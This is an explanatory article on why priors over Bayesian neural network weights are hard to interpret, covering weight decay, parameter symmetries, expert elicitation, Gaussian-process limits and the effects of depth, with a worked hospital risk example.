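# Why priors on Bayesian neural network weights are hard to interpret, and what that means for sensitive uses

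## What is a Bayesian neural network, and what does its prior do?

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) is a neural network whose adjustable numbers have probability distributions instead of single fixed values. The idea dates from the early 1990s, when a few researchers applied Bayesian statistics to neural networks. Bayesian statistics treats probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them as data arrive. BNNs are attractive because they indicate how far to trust a prediction. A network that is 95% confident in a wrong answer gives false assurance, whereas a report of high uncertainty lets a person step in before anyone acts, as Gillis and Trappenberg point out in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026). To learn these distributions from training data, someone must first choose a starting distribution, called the prior.

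A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of simple units arranged in layers, and with one layer between input and output (a "hidden" layer) the formula is

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ φ(bⱼ + Σᵢ uⱼᵢ xᵢ)

The x's are the inputs, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. The u's, v's and b's are the weights, though textbooks call the b's biases. The activation function φ is fixed in advance and is often just max(0, z); without it, f(x) would be linear in the inputs. For a yes-or-no question, another fixed function converts f(x) into a probability. A network with ten inputs, fifty hidden units and one output has 600 weights, and modern networks have millions or billions. Ordinary training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that reduce the error on the training examples, ending with one good setting of the weights.

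### From prior to prediction

A Bayesian analyst keeps many settings in play. Write w for the complete list of weights and D for the training data. The prior, p(w), is the distribution over weight settings before anyone has looked at the data. In the usual default, the standard Gaussian prior, every weight has its own independent normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance σ². The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability of the observed outcomes on the supposition that w is the right setting. For yes-or-no outcomes, one computes it by multiplying together the probabilities that w gives to what in fact happened in each case. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights after the data:

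p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The denominator, p(D), is the likelihood averaged over the prior, and it makes the posterior add up to one. Analysts can use Bayes' rule to revise their beliefs but, as *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) remarks, the rule doesn't specify what their initial beliefs should be.

For a new case x, the network's final probability for an outcome y is the posterior predictive:

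p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

In words, take the prediction of every possible weight setting, multiply it by the posterior probability of that setting, and add up the results.

Suppose a toy network has only two possible weight settings, A and B. For a certain patient, A gives a 10% risk of illness and B gives 40%. The training data contain eight earlier patients with the same readings as this patient, one of whom fell ill. The probability of that record is 0.1 × 0.9⁷, or about 0.048, under A, and 0.4 × 0.6⁷, or about 0.011, under B. So the data favour A by roughly four to one.

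Two analysts use this network with different priors. The neutral analyst puts 50% on A and 50% on B. Multiplying by the evidence gives odds of 0.5 × 4 to 0.5 × 1, so A gets 80% of the posterior and B gets 20%. The predicted risk is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%. The pessimistic analyst puts 20% on A and 80% on B. The odds become 0.2 × 4 to 0.8 × 1, so A and B each get 50% of the posterior, and the predicted risk is 25%. The patient, network and data are the same in both calculations, so the nine-percentage-point gap comes entirely from the prior.

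More evidence narrows the gap. After another eight patients with the same record, the odds in the data are about sixteen to one, and the two analysts arrive at 12% and 16%. A third such batch brings them to 10.5% and 12%. In this example, the pessimist's estimate always matches the other analyst's estimate from one batch earlier.

In real networks, the data determine some combinations of weights precisely and others hardly at all. MacKay's *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets* measures this by computing the ratio λ / (λ + α) for each independent direction in the space of weights, where λ is how sharply the fit to the data worsens along that direction and α is one divided by the prior variance. If the prior variance is 1/5, α is 5. A direction with λ = 45 then scores 0.9, so the data have mostly determined it, while a direction with λ = 0.5 scores 0.09, so it depends almost entirely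 on the prior. The sum of the scores is the "effective number of parameters determined by the data", which in a large network can be far smaller than the number of weights. Along the directions that the data barely determine, the posterior is close to a copy of the prior. MacKay therefore treats the prior as part of the model, so two networks with the same layout but different priors count as different models.

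### Two kinds of uncertainty

The 16% in the example combines two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that more data could remove, in this case about whether A or B is right. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even if the analyst knew the right setting, since a patient with a true risk of 10% may or may not fall ill. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (Charnock, Perreault-Levasseur and Lanusse, 2020) illustrates the difference with ten dice that someone has thrown and taken away. An observer remembers nine ones and a six. If the dice were fair, the chance of that result was 0.000017%. If each die was loaded to show a one 90% of the time and a six otherwise, it was about 38%. Uncertainty about which description fits the dice is epistemic, and a closer look at them would help to reduce it. Uncertainty about how a given set of dice will fall is aleatoric.

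For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which splits exactly into an aleatoric part (the average of the variances under A and B) and an epistemic part (the spread between the 10% and the 40%). The neutral analyst's total variance is 0.134, of which 0.120 is aleatoric and 0.014 is epistemic. The pessimist's total is 0.188, of which 0.165 is aleatoric and 0.023 is epistemic. Both analysts saw the same eight patients, so the prior alone changed the stated risk and raised the epistemic part by more than half. The split also depends on the choice of model. Gillis and Trappenberg call it a modelling convention rather than a property of the data, because the same variation can count as either aleatoric or epistemic depending on the class of models and the inputs. If the hospital adds a blood test to the inputs, the network could learn some of what looked like chance.

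### Estimating the posterior

With two settings the sum takes a minute. With millions of weights nobody can compute the integral, so every practical BNN relies on approximate inference, that is, on some method of estimating the posterior. Most of these methods draw or construct a number of weight settings w₁, …, w_M that stand in for the posterior, and average their predictions:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/M) Σₘ p(y | x, wₘ)

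Hamiltonian Monte Carlo produces such settings by simulating a particle that slides over the landscape of the posterior. Given unlimited time, its samples come from the true posterior. Researchers check faster methods against it, but it requires an extreme amount of computation because every small step of the particle takes a pass through the whole training set. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used 512 specialised processors to run it for a modest image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. The run took more computation than 60 million passes of ordinary training. They offered it as a measuring tool and stated that it was not a practical method. Five years later, in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) still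 describe full-data sampling as the gold standard and as impractical for large datasets.

Stochastic-gradient sampling takes similar steps but computes each one from a small random batch of the data, which makes the computation feasible but introduces some bias. Variational inference searches a simple family of distributions, most often an independent normal distribution for each weight, for the one closest to the posterior. The Laplace approximation finds the peak of the posterior, then fits a normal distribution around it, using the curvature at the peak to set the width.

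Two other methods are often discussed alongside these, although neither follows the Bayesian procedure. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) training keeps only the most probable weight setting. In the toy example, the neutral analyst would then report 10%, since A is the more probable setting, and ignore the one-in-five chance of B. A small change in the prior can also change the MAP prediction sharply. If an analyst moves the prior from 22/78 to 18/82, the averaged prediction rises from 24% to 26%, but the MAP prediction jumps from 10% to 40%. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, commonly five, trained separately from different random starting points. It requires no explicit prior. Even so, Izmailov and colleagues found that ensembles came closer to the predictions of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo than standard variational inference did, so the label "Bayesian" is a poor guide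 to which method comes nearest to the Bayesian answer.

### Weight decay as a Gaussian prior

Many engineers who would never describe their work as Bayesian use a Gaussian prior every day. Their name for it is weight decay: a small penalty on large weights, which keeps a network from fitting the accidents of its training data. The connection takes a few lines of algebra. MAP training looks for the w that makes the posterior as large as possible, or equivalently its logarithm:

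log p(w | D) = log p(D | w) + log p(w) − log p(D)

The term log p(D) does not depend on w, so it has no effect on where the maximum lies. If the prior is the standard Gaussian, log p(w) equals −(1/2σ²) Σⱼ wⱼ² plus a constant. Reversing the signs, MAP training minimises

−log p(D | w) + (1/2σ²) Σⱼ wⱼ²

The term −log p(D | w) is the error measure that engineers already minimise when they train a network. In classification it is the usual cross-entropy loss, and for numerical predictions with normally distributed noise it amounts to squared error. The added sum is weight decay. Its strength depends only on the prior variance, and a narrower prior gives a heavier penalty. Arbel and colleagues note that a Laplace prior, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than a normal distribution, gives a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, and that a completely flat prior gives no penalty.

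Engineers and statisticians can read the same formula very differently. For the CIFAR-10 network, Izmailov and colleagues used a prior variance of 1/5 and 40,960 training images. This corresponds to a penalty of 2.5 times each squared weight on the total loss, or about 0.00006 times each squared weight if the loss is averaged over the images, as engineers usually do. An engineer may try 0.00006 and 0.0006 and keep whichever does better on held-out images. To a statistician, an engineer who chooses 0.00006 has asserted that each weight, independently of the others, has a 95% chance of lying between −0.88 and 0.88, though nobody involved need have believed this.

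This hardly matters if the engineer stops at MAP training, because the penalty only has to work, and the engineer can check that on held-out data. It matters more once someone averages over the posterior, because the prior then also helps determine how widely the predictions spread, and so how uncertain the network appears. Wolpert's *Bayesian Backpropagation Over I-O Functions Rather Than Weights* shows that the most probable weights do not in general give the most probable input-output function, and that finding that function requires an extra correction term in training. A penalty on weights is therefore an indirect way to express a preference among functions, which are what a user cares about.

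Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, report that a Gaussian with one shared variance is still the standard prior on the weights, and add that it is "not a neutral modeling assumption". MacKay ran into a problem with this prior early on. He ranked networks by the evidence, p(D), and the ranking agreed very well with their errors on new data. The agreement became much poorer when all weights had to decay at the same rate, which is what one shared variance means.

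Researchers have read the penalty as a prior since the field began. In 1991, Buntine and Weigend's *Bayesian Back-Propagation* treated the penalty term as a form of prior probability and used approximate Bayesian methods to put error bars on a network's predictions. MacKay's work, usually dated to 1992, added the Laplace approximation and a way to set the strength of the decay from the data. In *Priors for Infinite Networks* (1994), Neal wrote that a prior over weights "lacks any direct meaning" and that the implied prior over functions is what matters, and derived that prior for networks of unlimited width. Neal's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1995), showed that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo could handle the integral for the small networks of the time. Practical variational and stochastic-gradient methods both appeared in 2011 and opened the way to larger networks.

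Concerns about the prior persisted despite these advances. Matsubara, Oates and Briol (2021) argue in *The Ridgelet Prior* that a BNN's final probability takes most of its meaning from the prior, yet users cannot easily state a belief about parameters when they can hardly trace how those parameters affect the output. They have healthcare, social care and the justice system in mind, where they say the accuracy and reliability of a network's predictions need careful assessment.

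## Why is it so hard to state a belief about one weight?

Statisticians use the word elicitation for the process of turning a person's knowledge into a probability distribution. For some models it works well. Suppose a hospital predicts an illness with logistic regression, a model in which each input has a single coefficient:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of illness and p / (1 − p) is the odds. Let x₁ be 1 for patients with a certain risk factor and 0 for everyone else. If x₁ changes from 0 to 1 and the other inputs stay the same, the log odds rise by β₁, which multiplies the odds by e^β₁. A doctor who has never heard of β₁ can still have an opinion about that multiplier. Say the doctor believes the risk factor doubles the odds and is 95% confident that the multiplier lies between 1.2 and 3.3.

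The analyst then takes logarithms, so the estimate of 2 becomes 0.69 and the limits become 0.18 and 1.19. A normal distribution has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean, so the standard deviation is (1.19 − 0.18) / 3.92, or about 0.26. The prior on β₁ is therefore a normal distribution with mean 0.69 and standard deviation 0.26. The doctor can check this prior without algebra. It implies that a patient whose risk would be 10% without the factor has a risk of about 18% with it, probably between 12% and 27%. If that sounds wrong to the doctor, the two of them revise the prior.

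*Expert-elicitation method for non-parametric joint priors using normalizing flows* (Bockting, Radev and Bürkner, 2024) describes the usual stages of elicitation. The analyst chooses an expert and the quantities to ask about, asks the questions, fits a distribution to the answers, and judges with the expert whether the distribution is adequate. Analysts often ask for more answers than they need to fit the distribution. The doctor's two limits already determine a normal distribution, so "doubles the odds" serves as a check. It agrees with the limits, whose midpoint on the log scale corresponds to a multiplier of 1.99. If the doctor had said 1.2 to 5, the midpoint would have been about 2.4, and the analyst would have had to ask again or fit a compromise.

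Elicitation has weaknesses even in cases like this. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Prior knowledge elicitation*, a review of the field, report that most people cannot express their knowledge as probabilities but will produce numbers if asked, sometimes after very superficial thought. Mathematically equivalent questions can get different answers. People judge tiny probabilities badly, so the tails of a prior are unreliable. The reviewers found very few projects that had compared several methods by experiment, and only a tiny share of the people who build such models used the few maintained tools. Elicitation also takes much more work as the number of parameters grows, because the conclusions depend on how the parameters behave jointly. One standard method needs d(d + 1)/2 numbers to describe how d parameters vary together, which is 10 for four parameters and 5,050 for a hundred.

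*AutoElicit* (2024), which proposes drawing priors from language models instead of human experts, explains that linear models suit elicitation in healthcare because each weight multiplies its input directly, so its effect on the prediction is clear. By contrast, Mikkola and colleagues call Bayesian neural networks an "extreme example" of models whose parameters an expert cannot be expected to understand.

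### A weight acts only through other weights

Suppose the hospital replaces logistic regression with the network of ten inputs and fifty hidden units from the previous section. Let x₁ now be blood pressure. The analyst asks the doctor about u₇₁, the weight that connects blood pressure to hidden unit 7. The effect of a small rise in blood pressure, as far as it passes through this unit, is

v₇ · φ′(z₇) · u₇₁, where z₇ = b₇ + Σᵢ u₇ᵢxᵢ

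and φ′ is the slope of the activation function. With max(0, z), an activation function that engineers call ReLU, the slope is 1 when z₇ is positive and 0 when it is negative. So if u₇₁ is 0.5, higher blood pressure raises the predicted risk when v₇ is 2 and lowers it when v₇ is −2. For every patient whose other readings make z₇ negative, it does nothing at all through this unit. The total effect of blood pressure is the sum of fifty such terms. The doctor may well have a view on the total, but medical training contains nothing about one term of it, let alone about one factor of one term.

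The meaning of a logistic regression coefficient also depends on what else is in the model. If the hospital adds a blood test, β₁ changes meaning because it now compares patients with the same blood test result. The doctor can answer the revised question about β₁, but the question about u₇₁ cannot be put in terms of patients.

*Priors for Neural Networks* (Lee, 2003) describes a network's parameters, apart from a few special cases, as merely coefficients in a basis expansion. They position, stretch and add up standard curves to produce the right shape. Many different sets of curves can add up to nearly the same shape. Lee cites an example by Robinson in which two fitted networks, each with three hidden units, have very similar curves but completely different parameter values.

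### Many weight settings, one function

In that example the curves were only similar. Other changes to the weights leave the function exactly the same. If hidden units 7 and 12 trade places, each keeping its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight, the network adds up the same fifty terms in a different order. Fifty units have 50! orderings, or about 3 × 10⁶⁴. With some activation functions, such as tanh, there are more such changes. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1 that satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight also leaves the network's function unchanged. Each of the fifty units can have its signs reversed or not, so every setting of the weights in a network with 50 tanh units is one of 2⁵⁰ × 50!, or about 3 × 10⁷⁹, settings that compute the same function. *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian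 Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues, 2023) gives the number for 128 tanh units as 1.31 × 10²⁵⁴.

Statisticians call a model non-identifiable when different parameter values describe the same input-output relationship, so that no amount of data can tell them apart. Neither the standard Gaussian prior nor the likelihood distinguishes between hidden units or between plus and minus, so the posterior doesn't either. As Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023) point out in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, the weights within a layer then have identical posterior distributions when considered separately. However many patients the hospital records, the exact posterior for the weight from blood pressure to unit 7 is the same as for the weight from blood pressure to unit 12. In a tanh network it is also symmetric around zero, so the probability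 that u₇₁ is positive stays at exactly 50%, whereas the data would soon show whether the doctor's β₁ was positive.

Averaging the weights doesn't help. *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (2024) analyzes a minimal network with one input, two ReLU hidden units, no biases and fixed output weights. The two best settings of its input weights are (α, −α) and (−α, α). If both output weights are 1, either setting gives the function α|x|, a V shape. The average of the two settings is (0, 0), which gives zero everywhere. In the paper's experiments, a single-peaked approximation to the posterior settled between the two peaks, where the network computes the wrong function.

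ReLU networks have another freedom, described in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026). Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number α and dividing its outgoing weight by α leaves the function unchanged, because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z). Since α can be any positive number, infinitely many weight settings give the same function. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that this rescaling does not work for tanh.

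The smallest example has one input and one hidden unit:

f(x) = w₂ · ReLU(w₁x)

The pairs (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function. For example, both output 3 when x = 3 and 0 when x is negative. If w₁ and w₂ have independent standard normal priors, the density of a pair is proportional to exp(−(w₁² + w₂²)/2). The sum of squares is 2 for (1, 1) and 100.01 for (10, 0.1), so the prior density is about e⁴⁹, or 2 × 10²¹, times higher at (1, 1). Both pairs give every dataset the same likelihood, so this ratio is the same in the posterior, however many patients the hospital has seen.

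This is consistent with probability theory. Adding up the density over all pairs of weights with the same product gives the prior on the function's slope, and Bayesian averaging does this automatically. But the density of a single weight setting cannot be a degree of belief in the function it computes. A doctor who knows that the slope is close to 1 knows roughly what the product w₁w₂ is, but nothing about either factor alone.

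The Gaussian prior does prefer some scalings to others, but this preference comes from its formula, not from anything known about patients. For a given slope, w₁² + w₂² is smallest when the two weights are equal in size. Laurent and colleagues prove that a whole network likewise has exactly one lightest version, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, among all its rescalings. Yet when they trained small networks of 392 weights with weight decay, none reached its lightest version. Approximate inference adds another difficulty. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) shows that current approximate posteriors give different densities to different weight settings of the same function, which breaks the link between uncertainty about the weights and uncertainty about the function.

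An analyst can remove the duplicates by rule. In a tanh network, for example, the rule could require the hidden units to appear in order of their biases and every outgoing weight to be positive. Wiese and colleagues show that one representative from each family of equivalent settings is enough to obtain the full posterior predictive, and they regard the duplicates as benign for that reason. According to the survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, mathematicians have also proved that, under known conditions, a tanh network's only duplicates come from reorderings and sign changes. The rule would therefore give each weight a definite value, but not a meaning that a doctor could use, since "unit 7" would now be the unit with the seventh-lowest bias. Duplicates are harder to remove from ReLU networks because some do not come from reordering or rescaling.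 For example, a unit that computes ReLU(ax + b) outputs 0 for every x when a and b are both 0, and also when a is 0 and b is −1.

In Bayesian statistics, a prior typically represents someone's belief about the unknown true value of a parameter. Matsubara and colleagues rightly put "true" in quotation marks when they say this of networks. The weight u₇₁ has no single true value for a belief to be about. A star, by contrast, has a mass whether or not an astronomer models it, as Mikkola and colleagues observe about physics, so a belief about that mass can be correct or mistaken.

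### Too many weights, in an architecture that keeps changing

Even if each weight had a clear meaning, there would be too many to consider one by one. At one minute per weight, the hospital's network of 600 weights would take the doctor ten hours, and a network with a million weights would take about eight years of forty-hour weeks. The doctor would also have to describe how the weights vary together, which takes d(d + 1)/2 numbers for d weights, or 180,300 for the hospital's network.

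The standard Gaussian prior avoids this work because its shared variance leaves only one number to choose. Nalisnick, Gordon and Hernández-Lobato (2020), in *Predictive Complexity Priors*, call such defaults "priors of convenience". Until shortly before they wrote, most researchers had assumed that the details of the prior hardly mattered. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still names ease of sampling and calculation as the attractions of weight priors, and adds that the large excess of weights makes it hard to see how their distribution relates to the data. *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) lists specifying priors among the main unsolved problems in Bayesian deep learning.

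A belief about a weight can also lose its basis when the architecture changes. *Parsimonious Inference* (Duersch and Catanach, 2021) describes architectures as pure abstractions, which practitioners keep modifying to get better results. Suppose an engineer has a good network in which unit 7 has the outgoing weight v₇ = 1, and then widens the layer. In the wider network, a new unit can have the same incoming weights as unit 7. Only the sum of the two outgoing weights then matters, so 0.5 and 0.5 work as well as 5 and −4. The engineer would no longer have grounds for a prior that puts v₇ close to 1, although nobody had learned anything new about the illness.

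Someone who has no belief about a weight might prefer a flat prior, which treats all values as equally plausible. Lee tried this for networks with logistic hidden units, whose activation function is an S-shaped curve like tanh, and found that the posterior was not a probability distribution. When the incoming weights of such a unit are very large, the unit is practically an on-off switch, and making them larger hardly changes its output on the data. The likelihood therefore levels off instead of falling to zero, so a flat prior over an infinite range gives a posterior with an infinite total. Lee had the same problem with Jeffreys priors, a classical family of priors designed not to depend on how the parameters are written down.

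Lee fixes this by cutting off the range at some large limit, arguing that the excluded functions are numerically indistinguishable from ones that remain. This gives a valid posterior. But if the limit is 1,000, a flat prior gives 99% probability that any particular incoming weight is larger than 10 in absolute value. For inputs of ordinary scale, a prior that expresses no opinion about the weights therefore implies a strong opinion about the function, close to a firm belief that every hidden unit acts as a switch.

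### Asking about predictions instead

One response is that experts need only judge predictions, never weights. Neal had already interpreted weight priors through the functions they imply, and a method called predictive elicitation takes a similar approach. The analyst asks the doctor how many of 100 patients with certain readings will fall ill, and a computer looks for a weight prior that produces similar predictions.

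Bockting and colleagues do this by simulation. Their software uses the prior predictive distribution,

p(y) = ∫ p(y | w) p(w) dw

which is the distribution of outcomes that the model expects before it has seen any data. The software draws parameter values from a candidate prior, simulates outcomes from them, measures how far these are from the expert's answers, and adjusts the prior to reduce the gap. It repeats this until the gap stops shrinking. They do not insist that every question must be about outcomes, since the better choice depends on the problem and the expert, and for the odds ratio of a risk factor the direct question is fine.

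The reply is good, but anyone who gives it concedes that the prior on the weights does not state a belief about the weights. The prior is a way to produce a distribution over predictions, and the belief is about those predictions. The prior is also not unique, since Bockting and colleagues get different priors that represent the expert's answers equally well when they run their method several times. They advise choosing among these with the expert's help or averaging them.

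Asking more questions would not always narrow the choice of prior, as the network w₂ · ReLU(w₁x) shows. Suppose one analyst gives both weights a standard deviation of 1, and another gives w₁ a standard deviation of 10 and w₂ a standard deviation of 0.1. The product w₁w₂ and every prediction have the same distribution under both priors. Yet the first analyst's prior density is about e⁴⁹ times higher at (1, 1) than at (10, 0.1), and the second analyst's is higher at (10, 0.1) by the same factor. This disagreement is harmless because it doesn't affect predictions, and for the same reason no question about patients could show that either analyst was wrong.

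Disagreements can remain about patients the doctor wasn't asked about. If each of the ten inputs has only three levels, low, medium and high, there are 59,049 kinds of patient, and the doctor will have patience for perhaps thirty. For the rest, the predictions depend on the architecture, the family of priors that the software searches, and to some extent where the search stops. Bockting and colleagues acknowledge that their more flexible priors need more input from the expert, including information about how parameters depend on one another. Scale was already a problem for older predictive methods. Mikkola and colleagues write that a classic method for linear regression can handle at least four inputs, but that extending it to hundreds is infeasible because the number of queries keeps growing.

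The questions also become harder to organise. *elicito* (2025), which describes a software package for elicitation, notes that a predictive method must translate beliefs about outcomes into priors on parameters as well as fit a distribution. Few doctors could do this unaided, and *PriorWeaver* (2025) finds that existing tools mainly serve people who already know Bayesian methods. Accepting the standard Gaussian prior avoids this work, but Nalisnick and colleagues warn that a prior that looks harmless on the weights can have unintuitive and damaging effects on the predictions.

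## What does the standard Gaussian prior assume about the network's outputs?

For a given architecture, each setting of the weights determines a function from inputs to outputs, so a prior on the weights also defines a probability distribution over functions, which researchers call the function prior. Its formula is usually complicated, but sampling from it is easy. In a prior predictive check, the analyst draws weights from the prior and simulates predictions, as in predictive elicitation, but then only inspects them. If the predictions look absurd to someone who knows the subject, the prior is unsuitable.

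### A "vague" prior on one patient's risk

Let f(x) be the log-odds of disease that the network gives for one patient, and suppose that before training, f(x) has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, written N(0, 10²). This prior expresses a strong belief that the patient is either almost certainly ill or almost certainly well. A risk of 1% corresponds to log-odds of −4.6 and a risk of 99% to +4.6, and about 65% of N(0, 10²) lies outside those limits. Only 17% of draws put the risk between 10% and 90%. An analyst who wants to stay neutral might still choose this prior, because it covers a wide range of log-odds and favors neither illness nor health.

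If the logit has an N(0, 1) prior, only about four draws in a million put the risk below 1% or above 99%, and 97% put it between 10% and 90%. Raising the standard deviation to about 1.7 makes all risks roughly equally likely.

The average risk over all draws is 50% under each of these priors, because the normal distribution is symmetric around zero. Checking only the average would therefore miss the difference between them, but their predictions differ after a single observation. Suppose one earlier patient with the same readings fell ill. By Bayes' rule, the predicted risk for the next such patient rises from 50% to 59% under N(0, 1), and from 50% to 92% under N(0, 10²), which few doctors would call an open-minded response to one case.

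The standard Gaussian prior can easily produce log-odds this extreme. The hospital's network has fifty ReLU units and ten inputs, which we scale to mean 0 and variance 1. If every weight has a prior variance of 1, the calculation is short. For a typical patient, the squared inputs add up to about 10. The bias adds 1, so the sum entering each hidden unit has variance 11. ReLU sets half of the draws to zero, so the unit's squared output averages 5.5. Fifty units give f(x) a variance of 50 × 5.5 = 275, or a standard deviation of about 17. About 77% of draws from the prior put the patient's risk below 1% or above 99%.

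If the analyst instead gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard deviation of f(x) falls to about 1, because f(x) multiplies outgoing weights by incoming ones, and dividing all the weights by 4 therefore divides the output by 16. In a ReLU network with ten layers of weights and no biases, doubling the weights multiplies the output by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The hospital's untrained network is almost always certain when its weights have a standard deviation of 1, and almost never certain when they have a standard deviation of 0.25.

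### Wide networks become Gaussian processes

The log-odds example concerns one patient at a time, but a function prior also determines how the predictions for different patients vary together. Neal worked this out for wide networks. The one-layer network with H hidden units computes f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ hⱼ(x), where hⱼ(x) is the output of unit j. All weights are independent with mean zero, and each vⱼ has variance ω²/H. *From Shallow Bayesian Neural Networks to Gaussian Processes* (2026) explains that dividing by H keeps the output's variance finite as the layer grows. Without this division, widening the hospital's layer from 50 to 5,000 units while leaving each weight's variance at 1 would raise the standard deviation of the log-odds from about 17 to about 166.

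The average of f(x) over the prior is zero, because each vⱼ has mean zero and is independent of hⱼ(x). For two inputs x and x′, the product f(x)f(x′) contains H² terms. Those that pair two different units average to zero, which leaves

k(x, x′) = E[f(x) f(x′)] = ω² E[φ(b + Σᵢ uᵢxᵢ) φ(b + Σᵢ uᵢx′ᵢ)]

Here E means the average over the prior. The output f(x) is a sum of H independent terms with the same distribution, so by the central limit theorem it approaches a normal distribution as H grows. By the same theorem, the outputs at any finite list of inputs become jointly normal. A distribution over functions with this property is called a Gaussian process (GP). In this limit, the prior on the weights affects the outputs only through the GP's kernel k, the formula for how strongly the values at two inputs are related.

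In the limit, the kernel depends on the outgoing weights only through their variance, so many choices of weight prior make no difference. For example, a normal prior and a uniform prior with the same variance converge to the same prior over functions as the layer widens.

Neal showed that the limit exists, but his argument doesn't supply the kernel for particular networks. Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks*, calculated it for certain activation functions and weight priors. This allows exact predictions from an infinitely wide network, with computation that grows with the cube of the number of training examples. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended the result to many layers. On CIFAR-10, their best Gaussian process labelled 55.7% of test images correctly, against 53.1% for the best conventionally trained network of the same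 fully connected ReLU type. So a wide network's function prior can be useful, at least when the variances and depth are tuned on held-out data, as they were here.

### Outputs that are tied together across all inputs

The kernel of a ReLU network shows what such a prior implies. Take the simplest case, with one positive input x, say a patient's age, and no biases. For positive x, ReLU(ux) = x · ReLU(u), so the input comes out of the average:

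k(x, x′) = ω² E[ReLU(u)²] · x x′ = ½ ω² σ² · x x′

where σ² is the variance of the incoming weights. The correlation between f(x) and f(x′) is k(x, x′) divided by the square root of k(x, x) · k(x′, x′). That is xx′/xx′ = 1, for every pair of ages. The outputs at any two ages are perfectly correlated.

This holds at any width, since f(x) = x · Σⱼ vⱼ ReLU(uⱼ) is always a straight line through zero. Suppose the hospital has plenty of data showing a 12% risk (log-odds of −2) for 20-year-olds, but no data on anyone else. The line then gives log-odds of −8 at age 80, which is a risk of 0.03%. The posterior is tightly concentrated around this figure, even though the data include no 80-year-olds.

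Biases loosen the connection without making it local. If the bias has the same prior variance as the incoming weight, the formula that Lee and colleagues reproduce for the ReLU kernel gives the correlation as

ρ = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π

where θ is the angle between the points (1, x) and (1, x′). For x = 5 and x′ = 10 the correlation is 0.995. Between x = 0 and any other input, however far away, it never falls below 1/π, or 0.32. Many statisticians would choose a kernel that fades with distance, such as exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²). With ℓ = 1.75, a value that Matsubara and colleagues use in an illustration, the correlation between 5 and 10 is 0.017.

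Matsubara and colleagues consider this fading of the covariance typically desirable, because it makes the network less certain about cases far from its training data. They point out that a BNN's covariance need not fade, and that even a bell-shaped activation function, which is itself local, may not make it do so. The spread of the ReLU prior does grow as x moves away from zero, but zero is only the origin of the scale used to measure x, and the data may lie anywhere on it.

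### What depth does

In a deep network, each layer's kernel is computed from the kernel of the layer below. For ReLU without biases, this means applying the formula for ρ repeatedly. For two inputs at right angles, the correlation between outputs is 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.49 after two, 0.74 after five and 0.87 after ten. With enough layers, the prior makes the outputs for any two inputs almost perfectly correlated. Lee and colleagues report that this happens in ReLU networks whatever the variances of the weights and biases.

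With tanh units, the outcome depends on the variances of the weights and biases. If the biases dominate, all inputs drift towards the same output, because they share the same biases. If the weights dominate, even similar inputs become dissimilar as they pass through the layers. On the boundary between these regimes, information about the inputs survives through many more layers. Lee and colleagues found that their GPs were most accurate near this boundary, and that accuracy dropped more quickly away from it at greater depth. The best variance for a weight therefore depends on how many layers the network has.

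In *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020) drew the weights of tanh networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers from N(0, 1) and plotted the resulting functions of a single input. As the depth increased, the curves tended towards horizontal lines, for which the input makes no difference to the prediction. An eight-layer network of this kind used for diagnosis would start with a prior close to certainty that a patient's readings are irrelevant, which no doctor believes. Tran and colleagues add that a fixed Gaussian prior isn't always a problem, but it can be, especially in deeper networks. They propose adjusting the weight prior until the network's functions resemble those of a chosen Gaussian process.

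### Networks of finite width

Real layers have a finite number of units, so their outputs aren't exactly Gaussian. *Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points* (2026) treats a finite network directly, with interactions that vanish only at infinite width, rather than as an approximation to a GP. For a single input x, once the weights into the hidden units are fixed, f(x) is a sum of normal variables vⱼ multiplied by fixed numbers hⱼ(x). It is therefore exactly normal, with a variance proportional to Σⱼ hⱼ(x)². In an infinitely wide layer, this variance is constant. In the hospital's fifty-unit network, the variance differs from draw to draw, with a standard deviation of about 32% of its mean. The prior on f(x) is thus a mixture of narrow and wide normal distributions, with more probability close to zero and at the extremes than a single normal distribution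 of the same variance.

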